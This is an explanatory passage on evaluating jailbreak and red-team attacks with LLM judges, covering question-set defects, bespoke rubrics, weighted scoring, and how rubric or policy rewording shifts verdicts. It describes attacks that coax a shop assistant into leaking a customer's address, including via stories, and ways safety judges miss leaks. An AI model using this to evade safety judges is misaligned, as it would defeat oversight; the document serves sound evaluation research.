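A scoring rule can also make a test broader than its objective. The toolkit's judge gives each attack a score from 0 to 1. According to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, a score of 0.3 means that the target engaged or leaked something helpful without committing the targeted violation, and by default 0.3 counts as a breach. Under that default, an assistant that named only the town could fail a test about the street address. The documentation suggests a threshold of 0.7 for testers who want to count only substantial compromise.

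### Defects in existing question sets

Many evaluators take their objectives from published sets of harmful questions. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, reviewed about 18,000 questions and responses from six widely used sets and found four kinds of defect. They built their own benchmark on four principles, each of which answers one of the defects:

- Some questions are unrefusable, meaning that targets answer them without any attack. The principle of model refusal keeps only questions that the targets refuse when somebody asks them plainly. Otherwise a success says nothing about the attack.
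- Some questions have an artificial context, such as an invented scenario. Under the principle of direct requirement, a question has to state the goal as a real attacker would. Huang and colleagues treat scenarios and translations as attacks to be tested, so they don't belong in the question.
- Some questions are only superficially malicious. Delete a word such as "illegally" and the same answer would serve an innocent person. The principle of malicious intent excludes a question if its answer could serve a harmless purpose without substantial changes.
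- Some questions are ambiguous. The principle of answerable structure requires a question to be specific enough to have a definite answer. One question that fails asks about using malware to extract "sensitive information" without saying what type of malware or which information.

Answerable structure matters most for calibration drift, because nobody can list what a successful answer must contain until the question asks for something definite. Huang and colleagues write such a list for every question as a bespoke rubric. The other principles mostly determine what a success means once the judge has found one, although artificial context can also confuse the judge. If the question contains a story, the judge has to work out which parts of a response answer the question and which merely continue the story.

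The researchers kept 200 of an initial 1,823 questions and had to modify most of the 200. This suggests that vague or otherwise defective objectives are common in the sets evaluators use, though the researchers also wanted a compact benchmark and would have dropped many questions anyway.

The best attack scored about 30% on the new benchmark, while scores above 90% had been reported for some attacks on older ones. This drop can't be attributed to the narrower questions, because Huang and colleagues changed the scoring at the same time, from an overall verdict to the share of listed points that a response contains. A response that earns partial credit under the new system might have counted as a full success under an old one. Their main tests compare scoring systems on the same questions, rather than comparing a vague version of a question with a narrow one.

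### When the judge has to infer the objective

Sometimes a judge gets no objective, as when it scans logged conversations or when the tester hands it a long transcript and asks whether anything harmful happened. Suppose the stranger spends ten messages asking the shop's assistant about a parcel, the neighbourhood and delivery times. The stranger may want the customer's address, or to know when the customer is out. If the judge assumes the second and the assistant reveals the address, the judge could mark a successful attack as a failure.

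Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *ObjexMT*, tested how well models recover an unstated objective. They gave six models 2,817 conversations in which an attacker pursued a harmful goal over several turns. Each model had to state the goal in one sentence and report its confidence. GPT-4.1 then compared the answer with the dataset's statement of the goal, using a cut-off the researchers had set with 300 human-labelled examples.

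The models were right about the objective between 47% and 61% of the time, and accuracy depended more on the source of the conversations than on the model. Average accuracy was 80.9% on conversations written by people, 57.0% on a set of mixed origin, and 24.3% on conversations that software generated from single requests. Because of this distribution shift, a judge that passed a check on human-written attacks would be wrong about the objective of about three in four automated ones.

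The models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Among answers given with at least 0.90 confidence, the share that were wrong ranged from 14.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 47.7% for Qwen3-235B. Sending only low-confidence answers to a person for review would therefore miss many errors.

The true accuracy may be somewhat lower than these figures, because experts disagreed with 18% of the matches that GPT-4.1 accepted in the labelled sample. Current models may well do better, as all six tested date from 2025 or earlier. Kim and colleagues also did not measure how a wrong guess about the objective affects the score. A judge that thinks the stranger wants the customer's phone number might still object to the assistant giving out an address. But giving the judge the objective, as Kim and colleagues recommend, takes almost no effort in an ordinary red-team evaluation, because the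 tester chose it.

### Evidence that specific wording helps

The most direct evidence comes from agents that test computer security. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent try to break into a practice network, then used 13 models to judge transcripts of its work against a list of yes-or-no requirements. The best judge reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.83 against human experts, compared with 0.49 for random answers.

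Some of the errors came from judges adding requirements. For example, one requirement was that the agent should not repeat scans for data it already had, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed the agent on it for scanning too little, which a separate requirement covered. When the researchers made such requirements more specific, these errors went away and F1 rose. The human experts had understood the original wording, so an objective that seems narrow enough to the person who wrote it may still be loose enough for a judge to add to it.

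Caldwell and colleagues don't report scores from before and after the rewording, so the size of the gain is unknown. They also reworded requirements after seeing where the judges went wrong, so the changes may not help as much on new transcripts. Ten of the 13 judges had a higher F1 on requirements about what the agent achieved than on requirements about how discreetly it worked, though GPT-4.1 did better on discretion. This fits the idea that end states are easier to check, but the two groups of requirements also differ in subject and in the expertise needed.

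Some evidence, though, suggests that people overstate one benefit of checkable criteria. Strands Agents claims in its documentation, without data, that such criteria keep verdicts consistent from run to run. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) measured this consistency with four judges on two writing tasks from human resources. Some questions were objective, such as whether a text stayed within a word limit, and others were subjective, such as whether its tone was constructive. Repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time for both kinds. If vague criteria made verdicts unstable, verdicts on the subjective questions should have agreed less often.

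The reasons behind the verdicts were less stable. On questions that involved counting, the judges gave the same justification in as few as 19% of runs, often because they counted a different number of words each time. When the question was whether a particular item appeared in the text, more than 90% of justifications matched. "Does the response contain the street address?" asks whether an item is present, whereas "does it reveal more than three personal details?" requires a count. Shergadwala recommends using code to check anything that code can verify.

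These results measure how consistently a judge repeats its verdicts. They don't show that the verdicts are accurate, because a judge can interpret "private information" in the same odd way 20 times in a row. Shergadwala's experiment also wasn't designed to measure drift between attacks, targets or judges.

ReliableBench, the set of easier requests from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, shows that judges score some harmful behaviours more accurately than others, but not that narrow objectives are the reason. The paper ranked 100 behaviours by how accurately four judges had scored them, then added them to a set one by one, from easiest to hardest. Average accuracy fell as the set grew. It was 70% for the top 41 behaviours, up from a baseline that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

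The researchers got this gain by selecting behaviours on judge accuracy, not by rewriting objectives, so it shows that some behaviours are easier to judge than others. The reason might be their wording, their subject or the kind of response they provoke. Part of the gain is probably luck. If the ranking used the balanced set of 2,746 responses, each behaviour had about 27 on average, which is few enough for accuracy to vary a good deal by chance. Even if all 100 behaviours were equally hard, picking the 41 that happened to score best would raise the average by roughly 5 to 9 points. A fair test would score the chosen behaviours on new responses, preferably with new judges. Even after selection, 70% accuracy is poor on a test where guessing gets 50%.

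So the case for specific objectives rests mainly on the mechanism, with some support from experiments that also changed other things. Wan and colleagues found that the evaluator closest to their human labels (kappa 0.81) was a GPT-4o judge whose prompt spelled out its criteria and asked for a yes or no, but that prompt differed from the others in several ways. Caldwell and colleagues came closest to varying specificity alone, but they give no figures for that comparison.

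A cleaner experiment would have one judge score the same responses, drawn from several attacks and targets, under both the vague and the narrow wording. People would have to label the responses separately for each wording, because the right answer to "did it leak private information?" can differ from the right answer to "did it state the address?". For the same reason, comparing accuracy between the wordings would reveal little about drift. It would be more useful to check whether the judge's true and false positive rates vary less between attacks when the objective is narrow.

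### What narrow objectives leave out

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, make a broader case for narrowing. They start from older research on image classifiers, where the aim was to find the largest change in a model's output that an attacker could cause:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x)

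Here f is the model, x is the original input, C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, and d measures the distance between two outputs. For an image classifier, d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Language models have no accepted d for harm, so evaluators have to use a judge instead, and a new version of the judge can change the result of the evaluation.

Schwinn and colleagues propose working on smaller problems for which d is easy to define. One example is testing whether a model will use slurs when told to, since software can detect slurs much more reliably than it can judge harm in general. Another is testing a model trained to withhold a key unless it receives a hidden input. The experimenter knows that a successful attack exists and can check objectively whether the model revealed the key. They also want benchmarks to test one type of harm at a time.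 Some models were never trained to avoid reproducing copyrighted text, for example, so a combined score mixes developers' choices with models' resistance to attack.

They present this approach as a complement to realistic testing and set out the objections to it. Progress on a simplified task can create a false sense of security. For example, image classifiers that resisted small, mathematically defined changes to a picture could still fail when the colours changed. People testing language models by hand have found weaknesses that automated tests had missed. Many threats to new kinds of AI agent also have no precise definition yet, and people have to discover them before they can write narrow objectives.

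A measurable objective can still mislead. One suggestion from Schwinn and colleagues is to score attacks by how much they raise the probability of an affirmative reply to a harmful request. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute this exactly, without a judge. But an assistant that says "Certainly" and then provides nothing has done no harm. The measure may be good for comparing search algorithms, which is mainly what they want it for, but it would be a bad estimate of how often customers' addresses leak.

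The choice of objectives can also tilt a benchmark towards harms that are easy to check. It is easier to check whether a response contains a street address than whether it contains subtle propaganda, which depends on what readers would believe. Wan and colleagues' labeller counted fake news as a success only if it could plausibly do harm. That standard is sensible but hard to turn into something a judge can look up. If evaluators drop such objectives because judges handle them badly, targets may look safer in those areas than they are.

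Selecting fewer objectives also makes the measured success rate less precise. With 41 objectives and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±15 percentage points, compared with ±10 for the original 100 behaviours. When comparing two similar targets, more reliable verdicts may not make up for this loss of precision.

Huang and colleagues' principle of model refusal has a less obvious drawback. It removes any question the assistant doesn't refuse, so the test would miss an assistant that gives the address to anybody who asks, which is the worst possible privacy failure. Excluding such questions makes sense for comparing attacks, but a shop that wants to know whether its assistant is safe should keep them in.

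Testers usually limit these losses by writing several narrow objectives instead of one broad one. The shop could test separately for the address, the phone number and the times when the customer is at home, and report a rate for each. This covers the phone number, which the address objective missed, but only because somebody thought of it. To find harms that nobody has listed, testers still need to read some transcripts without a fixed objective and write new objectives based on what they find.

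## Rubrics written for one objective

Even with a narrow objective, the judge must still decide how much of the outcome a response must contain. Suppose the customer lives at 12 Mill Lane, Ashford, and the stranger asks for the address. The assistant replies, "I can't share customers' addresses. The driver left the parcel with the next-door neighbour, at 14 Mill Lane." The assistant has refused, but it has also revealed the street and roughly which house. A judge with a general rubric about harmful disclosure has to weigh the refusal against the leak, and two judges may well do so differently.

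With a bespoke rubric, the judge checks what the response contains, such as whether it names the street and gives the house number. The person who writes the rubric still makes a value judgement, but makes it in advance by choosing which facts to list. The judge then checks every response to that objective against the same list.

### How GuidedEval scores a response

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark's scoring system, GuidedEval, on this idea. For each question, they listed the points a useful answer would have to give the attacker. Each point is either an entity, which the answer has to name, or an action, which it has to explain. A question has at most three of each and 4.3 points on average. Each point had to be objectively identifiable, critical to the attacker's goal and directly usable. Six experts on language model safety then reviewed the lists.

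The judge receives the question, the response and all the points in one call. For each point, it writes a reason and then answers yes or no. The prompt includes examples of matching content and an instruction to accept anything else that fits the description. Huang and colleagues often worded points as "at least one" of something, so the judge doesn't have to decide how many are enough.

The score for a response R is the share of points it matches:

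S(R) = points matched / points listed

GuidedEval's attack success rate is the average of S over all questions. A response that matches one of four points scores 0.25, whereas the usual attack success rate would count it as either a success or a failure.

The method is meant to reduce the effect of tone on scores. In one of the paper's examples, a target model answered a question about fraud sarcastically but included some usable information. Three systems with general rubrics scored the response as harmless, while GuidedEval gave it partial credit.

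### A rubric for the address objective

Here is a rubric of the same kind for the objective "tell the stranger the customer's current street and house number". The judge also gets the customer's record, which shows 12 Mill Lane as the current address and 4 Station Road as the previous one.

| Point | Answer "yes" if | Answer "no" if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Street (entity) | The response states "Mill Lane", in any wording or language, or confirms it when the stranger guesses | It gives only the town, the previous street or an invented one |
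| 2. House number (entity) | The response states or confirms 12 as the house number, in digits or words | It gives another number, or uses 12 for something else |
| 3. Link to the customer (action) | The response presents something counted under point 1 or 2 as the customer's current home, even inside a story | It mentions the street or number without connecting it to the customer |

The reply about the neighbour names the street and makes clear that the customer lives there, so it matches points 1 and 3. It doesn't match point 2, because 14 is the neighbour's number. The score is 2/3. Someone who thinks this is too low could widen point 2 to cover any statement that narrows the search to two or three houses, but they would have to use the wider version for every attack and every target.

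The rubric also settles cases that the objective left open. The previous address scores 0, and so does an invented one, which the judge can now recognise because it has the record. A confirmed guess of the full address scores 1. An evaluator who needs a yes-or-no verdict still has to choose a cut-off. The neighbour reply counts as a success if half the points are enough, but as a failure if the attack needs all three.

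### GuidedEval's results

Huang and colleagues scored ten attacks on five targets with three judge models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-v1.5-pro. They compared GuidedEval with the judge prompts from HarmBench (a yes-or-no verdict), PAIR (a score out of ten) and StrongREJECT (zero for a refusal, otherwise the average of ratings for specificity and convincingness). The average variance between the judges' scores was 0.0077 for GuidedEval and between 0.043 and 0.045 for the other three, a reduction of 82% to 83%. The paper's headline figure of at least 76.03% comes from a comparison with StrongREJECT's specificity rating alone. Against the convincingness rating alone, the reduction is 73%.

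Most of this reduction could come from averaging. If one of three judges dissents on a yes-or-no verdict, its score differs from the others by 1. If it dissents on one of four rubric points, its score differs by 0.25, which contributes a sixteenth as much variance. Since there are four points to disagree about, the expected variance falls to about a quarter, even if the judges are no more reliable on each point than on the single verdict. With 4.3 points, HarmBench's 0.0435 would fall to about 0.010, which is most of the way to 0.0077. This assumes that errors on different points are independent. If a judge that misreads a response tends to get all its points wrong, averaging helps less and more of the reduction comes from the rubric.

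Low scores may also reduce the variance between judges. The attacks matched only about 12% of the listed points on average, and judges rarely disagree about content that is plainly absent.

The paper controls for neither effect. It could have compared disagreement point by point, averaged four separate verdicts from each general rubric, or compared variance only among responses with similar scores. It looks at non-zero scores separately only to describe how they are distributed. GPT-4o also refused to score 2.44% of cases, and the researchers filled the gaps with top scores, which probably had a smaller effect in the other direction by adding some disagreement.

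The false positive results are better evidence that the points themselves help. Huang and colleagues picked out five kinds of failed response that might fool a judge:

| Kind of failed response | GuidedEval | PAIR | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to help, then refuses | 5.6% | 16.9% | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| Gives only general advice | 9.1% | 10.1% | 24.6% | 13.3% |
| Rephrases the question | 5.2% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 63.6% |
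| Garbled text | 3.6% | 15.2% | 11.4% | 36.3% |
| Answers a different question | 7.1% | 11.8% | 38.8% | 22.2% |

GuidedEval has the lowest rate in every row, though its difference from PAIR on general advice is negligible. The gaps are largest for responses that sound cooperative but give no useful information, such as "To find where a customer lives, one needs to know the customer's address". A judge checking for a street name has no reason to credit this response.

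The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Doubao-v1.5-pro sorted the responses into the five kinds, and the researchers acknowledge that a few did contain some harmful information, so not every "false positive" was an error. Second, the rates for the graded systems appear to be average scores rather than counts. In the general-advice row, the yes-or-no systems' rates correspond to whole numbers of responses in a sample of 151, but GuidedEval's would correspond to 13.7 responses. If the rates are averages, a failed response that wrongly matches one point in four counts as a quarter of a false positive for GuidedEval, whereas every mistake by HarmBench counts in full. The comparison with PAIR and StrongREJECT is fairer because they also give partial scores.

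To check the LLM judges against people, two experts labelled 700 cases, agreeing with each other on 93.4%. DeepSeek-V3, the judge used for the paper's main results, agreed with the first expert on 97.1% of cases and with the second on 94.9%. The corresponding figures were 92.5% and 88.5% for GPT-4o, and 92.8% and 89.5% for Doubao.

The judges probably differ more than these percentages suggest. Huang and colleagues drew the 700 from 32,491 cases, but the attacks produced only about 7,000 responses, so each case was probably a single scoring point. If every rater marked about 12% of points as present, answering "no" every time would give about 88% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.7 between the experts, 0.76 and 0.86 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.46 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. These results strongly support using DeepSeek-V3, but they don't support the paper's suggestion that users can freely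 substitute a cheaper judge. If the experts only decided whether each listed point was present, the check also provides little evidence about whether the lists contain the right points.

### The same judges with and without a rubric

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, gave three judges the same responses under three sets of instructions. Each set led to a single verdict of safe or unsafe, so averaging can't explain differences between the results. Under the first, the judges decided only whether the response was harmful. The second added a detailed description of the relevant category of harm. The third used a bespoke rubric that listed an average of 4.5 harmful behaviours, each with its own exemptions, such as an explicit refusal or a purely conceptual discussion. Under this rubric, a response was unsafe if it showed any listed behaviour that no exemption covered.

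Three experts labelled 236 of the responses. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority.

| Judge | General question | Category description | Bespoke rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |

The best judge, Hy3, made 30 errors with the general question and 11 with the rubric. The judges also agreed more with one another when they used the rubrics. Across all the tested responses, kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.56 to 0.77 with the general question and from 0.83 to 0.86 with the rubrics. The category description had almost no effect on accuracy, although the experts had used the same one. The experts never saw the rubrics, so the judges' higher agreement with them can't come from a shared checklist.

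Some of the gain may come from structured reasoning, because the comparison also changed how the judge answered. It had to answer in one word when given the general question or the category description, but with the rubric it had to answer each item and record evidence before giving a verdict. Hy3 was one of the three judges and also wrote the rubrics, which may have given it an advantage, though the other two judges improved as well.

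Because one flagged item is enough for an unsafe verdict, the chance of a false positive grows with the number of items, as it does with the number of repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of items and the errors are independent, a harmless response judged on rubrics averaging 4.5 items has about a 9% chance of an unsafe verdict. GuidedEval, which averages over the items, would give the same response a score slightly above zero. The exemptions are partly meant to reduce these errors.

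Neither study tested whether a bespoke rubric keeps a judge's error rates steady from one attack to another, which matters most for calibration drift. The closest evidence comes from *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of national-security and public-safety requests in English and Korean. It extends *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), which contains 500 adversarial prompts, each with its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions. To build *ROK-FORTRESS*, people translated the prompts and rubrics and, where necessary, replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones.

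Two people labelled 1,489 rubric items and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.874. The best panel of three LLM judges, deciding by majority vote, reached a kappa of 0.736 against the human labels, so the judges were clearly less reliable than the people. Accuracy also varied with the prompt version. The panel that did best on the original English prompts scored an F1 of 0.882 on them, but only 0.754 on the Korean versions with Korean settings.

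Some of that fall is a selection effect, because the researchers had picked the panel as the best of 2,024 on the English prompts. They chose their final panel for its results across all versions, and those results still ranged from 0.783 to 0.864. Distribution shift therefore still affected the judges, even though they used expert-written rubrics with equivalent questions. Without a comparison with a general rubric on the same items, it is unclear whether the bespoke rubrics reduced the variation.

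### Requirement trees and fail conditions

A flat list of points suits a short answer, but for long transcripts of an AI agent's work, Caldwell and colleagues arranged their requirements in a tree. The whole task sits at the top and splits into objectives, discretion and thoroughness, which split again until each requirement is a yes-or-no question. The rubric's designers weighted each requirement, and the score at every branch is the weighted average of the scores below it.

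Suppose the shop tests an assistant that can look up orders. One branch, "keeps the address private", has a weight of 3 and contains questions about the street and the house number. Another, "follows procedure", has a weight of 1 and contains questions about whether the assistant verified the caller's identity and logged the request. An assistant that does both but gives out the full address scores 0 on the first branch and 1 on the second, or 0.25 overall. Someone who saw only the total might think the assistant had partly protected the customer. Trees help testers find where an agent went wrong, but a tester who wants to know whether the attack succeeded should read the privacy branch separately.

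Caldwell and colleagues' best judge matched the human verdict on 85% of the individual requirements. That figure ignores the requirements' weights, so it doesn't show how closely the judge's overall grades would match people's. It also comes from only three transcripts, which averaged 138 agent actions, and the human experts had helped write the rubric. The judge scored each requirement in a separate run, which cost about $9 per transcript in total. Separate runs keep a general impression of the agent from influencing every answer, but they also hide the rest of the rubric from the judge, which may be why some judges penalised the agent for things another requirement already covered.

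*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests military planning rather than safety, using 1,257 expert-written items that each have a question, a pass condition and a fail condition. The judge lists only the items that a plan fails, with quoted evidence and an explanation tied to the fail condition. Any item it doesn't list counts as a pass.

For the address objective, such an item might be "Does the response reveal the house number?", with "gives only a neighbour's number" as a fail condition. This would settle the Mill Lane case explicitly. Counting items the judge doesn't list as passes would be risky, though, because a judge that overlooked this item would report a leak that never happened, so a red-team rubric should require an answer to every item.

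Four planners graded 190 of the benchmark's verdicts, and on two measures the judge did slightly worse than a typical planner. Its kappa averaged 0.40 against each planner individually, while the planners averaged 0.43 with one another. When the researchers held out one planner at a time and compared both with the majority of the other three, the judge averaged 0.46 and the held-out planner 0.52. The judge reached 0.54 against the majority of all four, but that isn't comparable with the planners' 0.43, because a majority is a steadier standard than one person's opinion and the 0.54 leaves out 26 items on which the planners split evenly. The researchers had also chosen the judge's prompt using the same sample, and two other judges reached only 0.43 and 0.34 against the majority.

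Agreement was worst on items that described mistakes, with a kappa of 0.37 for ordinary mistakes and 0.21 for critical ones. The graders' notes suggest that the labels were confusing, because "pass" on these items meant that the plan had made the mistake. The researchers later had to correct 13 items that were worded the wrong way round. Red-team rubrics can easily cause the same confusion, since "pass" could mean that the attack succeeded or that the assistant behaved well, so "present" and "absent" are safer labels.

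### Agreement with people in other benchmarks

Other recent benchmarks with item-specific rubrics report human checks. *PRBench* (2025) covers professional tasks, *SecRespond* (2026) tests agents that respond to security breaches, and *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics to score research plans.

| Source | Subject | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
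| Huang and colleagues | Jailbreak responses | 97.1% and 94.9% agreement | 93.4% agreement |
| Li and colleagues | Harmful requests | 95.3% agreement | All three agreed on 97.9% |
| Lee, Maurya and colleagues | National security and public safety | Kappa 0.736 | Kappa 0.874 |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Security agents | 85% agreement | No disagreements found |
| *SecRespond* | Defensive security | Weighted kappa 0.94 | One expert only |
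| *PRBench* | Professional tasks | Kappa about 0.60 | Kappa 0.589 |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Military planning | Kappa 0.40 (average with each planner) | Kappa 0.43 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the statistics and the human tasks differ. The weighted kappa for *SecRespond*, for example, penalises small score differences much less than large ones, and the sample deliberately covered all ten environments. But the table shows that a list of specific questions doesn't guarantee high agreement, even among experts. People agreed closely on whether a response contained particular harmful content and much less on whether an inference in a plan was sound. Splitting an objective such as subtle propaganda into points therefore probably wouldn't make it as easy to score as the address.

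Judges are usually lenient, but they can also be stricter than people about partial matches. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, when experts decided that a plan did not satisfy a rubric item, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they often rejected items that experts accepted, probably because judges and experts interpreted partial fulfilment differently. In a red-team evaluation, a judge that is too strict in this way would understate the success rate.

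### Costs and blind spots

Writing a separate rubric for each objective takes a lot of work. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues needed between 74 and 170 items for each of ten scenarios. Li and colleagues avoided much of this work by having a model write a rubric for each of their 3,489 prompts. Experts checked 252 of these rubrics and rejected only one, but judging whether a finished rubric looks reasonable is easier than noticing what it leaves out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the generated category descriptions on which their rubrics depend may miss rare, new or very local harms. Rubrics for dangerous requests also need protection because they list what a useful answer would contain, so Huang and colleagues restrict access to theirs.

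The most serious weakness is that a rubric can miss a way to achieve the objective. Suppose the assistant never names the street but tells the stranger to take the second left after the station and look for the blue door opposite the church. The stranger can find the house, yet the response scores 0 out of 3. Huang and colleagues argue that their lists cover the core of each harmful goal and needn't include every detail. That is reasonable for extra details, but it doesn't help when a response achieves the goal in a way the list doesn't cover.

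Omissions can also create drift between attacks. If the rubric lists plain addresses but omits directions, an attack that tends to produce directions will look weaker than one that tends to produce addresses, and every judge will agree because they all use the same list. Evaluators can check for omissions by reading a sample of the responses that scored zero. If they find a missing way to meet the objective, they have to add it and rescore everything, and the edit may change other verdicts.

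Equal weighting causes a different problem. A response that reveals only that the customer lives at number 12 scores 2/3 because it matches points 2 and 3. The Mill Lane reply gets the same score, although a street is much more useful to the stranger than a house number alone. Huang and colleagues considered weighting points by risk but decided this was too subjective. They also considered giving extra credit for points that matter only in combination, but many questions had no clear structure of that kind.

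Lee, Maurya and colleagues do use weights. Each rubric item has a weight w of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how dangerous that kind of information is in its field, and y is 1 if the panel finds the content and 0 if it doesn't:

score = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A safe refusal scores 0. If the address rubric gave the street a weight of 3 and the other two points a weight of 1 each, the Mill Lane reply would score 0.8 and the bare house number 0.4. That seems closer to the real difference in harm, but the weights are arbitrary, and another evaluator might choose 2 or 5 for the street. Each weight also depends partly on which of seven types of harm an item belongs to, and two people who sorted 97 items into those types reached a kappa of only 0.57. Weights can therefore bring back some of the disagreement that the yes-or-no questions removed.

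Scores from different rubrics don't share a unit. A score of 2/3 on the address means something different from 2/3 on an objective with six points, and an objective with one point can't produce a partial score. Splitting one point into two changes the score even if the target stays the same.

Averages can hide large differences between attacks for the same reason. Suppose two attacks each try 100 objectives, and each objective has four points. The first attack matches one point on every objective, while the second matches all four points on 25 objectives and none on the rest. GuidedEval gives both a success rate of 25%, though the first may never have produced anything usable and the second succeeded completely 25 times. Reporting both the average and the share of objectives with every point matched would distinguish them.

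## How rubric wording can shift verdicts

Evaluators usually revise their rubrics. Suppose the shop has a branch on Mill Lane, and the judge keeps mistaking the branch's address for the customer's. The rubric's author tightens point 3 to require an explicit statement that the customer lives at the address. The edit removes these mistakes and causes no new ones on the validation set, which contains only replies to plain requests. Then a tester tries an attack that gets the assistant to write a story in which the customer walks home to 12 Mill Lane. The judge marks point 3 as absent because the story only implies that the customer lives there. The full leak now scores 2/3, so the attack counts as a failure if success requires all three points.

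The judge model is the same, but the edit changed its decision rule. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, write the score as

M(p, x) = J(p, x; r)

where J is the judge model, r the rubric, p the prompt and x the response. Changing r produces a different measuring instrument M, even if J stays the same. The rule that turns scores into verdicts matters too. When Wan and colleagues took one judge's scores from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as a success, the attack success rate was 4.6%. Counting only a 5 gave 1.3%.

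### Edits that pass validation and fail elsewhere

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, call this problem rubric-induced preference drift. If A is the judge's agreement with human labels, an edit causes this drift when it meets two conditions:

A(new rubric, benchmark) ≥ A(old rubric, benchmark) − ε

A(new rubric, new domain) < A(old rubric, new domain) − τ

The benchmark is the labelled data evaluators use to check the edit, and the new domain is the data they then apply it to. The tolerance ε is small, and τ is the smallest loss that counts as drift.

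In the experiments, a judge read two responses and picked the more helpful or the less harmful one under a general rubric. Each test set had 1,000 pairs, and random guessing would score 50%. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy with the original rubric and with an edited one, then the loss that remained in the new domain after each of three remedies.

| New domain | Benchmark accuracy | New-domain accuracy | Loss with worked examples | Loss with a three-judge vote | Loss with a second benchmark |
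|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% (−9.5) | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% (−4.6) | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness, RMB dataset | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% (−27.9) | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% (−7.1) | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

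Adding two or four correctly judged pairs to the judge's prompt as worked examples barely helped Qwen. With Gemma 3 27B as the judge, the examples recovered some accuracy on RMB but worsened results on the real-world questions.

The vote combined Qwen's verdicts with those of Gemma and DeepSeek-V3. All three used the same edited rubric, which had hurt each of them on RMB, so they tended to be wrong on the same cases. The vote may have helped even less than it appears from the table, because Ding and colleagues compared it with Qwen alone under the original rubric. A vote under the original rubric might have scored higher than Qwen did, which would make the loss that remained after voting larger.

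Checking against a second benchmark was usually the best remedy, but it failed completely in the worst case, the edited rubric for RMB. That rubric also passed this check, and Qwen's accuracy on the second benchmark rose from 86.9% to 89.2%.

Reading the rubrics didn't reveal the problem either, since both people and language models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, the question was "Do you cheat when playing games?" Human labellers preferred a reply that explained why cheating is unfair. Under the edited rubric, the judge chose a bare denial, because the rubric put more weight on engaging as little as possible with a harmful premise. That priority makes sense for dangerous requests, but this request was harmless.

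These losses are much larger than an ordinary edit would cause, because Ding and colleagues searched for rubrics that did well on the benchmark and badly elsewhere. The abstract of *When Rubrics Backfire*, another version of the same work, gives the 27.9% figure without mentioning this search. When the researchers refined rubrics for benchmark accuracy alone, Qwen's accuracy in the new domains changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 percentage points. Across all three judges, the largest change was a gain of 8.1 points. Careless editing can therefore raise or lower accuracy by several points, and benchmark results do little to predict which will happen.

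### Rewording that keeps the meaning

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether a judge's verdicts change when a safety policy is reworded but keeps its meaning. In a task closer to red-team judging, the judge read the policy and one transcript of an AI agent's work, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers changed the policy's sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved its exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the original meaning.

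Judges also change some verdicts when they read the same prompt twice, so Weng and colleagues subtracted that noise:

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on a plain rerun

The excess was 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini (too small to distinguish from zero), 3.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.6-sol had none. Without the correction for disagreement between identical runs, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked the most sensitive to wording, because two of its runs on the same prompt disagreed 6.8% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 9.1% as the largest effect of any single kind of rewrite, but its results include 10.4%, for Gemini when the sentence structure changed.

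Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, a real change that should alter verdicts. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts flipped, nearly all from unsafe to safe. For every judge, this change flipped at least four times as many verdicts as the cosmetic changes did. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength.

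Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Even a few per cent of verdicts changing can distort the reported rate for a safe target, especially if most change in the same direction.

Larger differences between prompts have larger effects. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 judge prompts that varied in structure and framing. On one judge, changing only the prompt moved the share of responses marked harmful by up to 24.2 percentage points.

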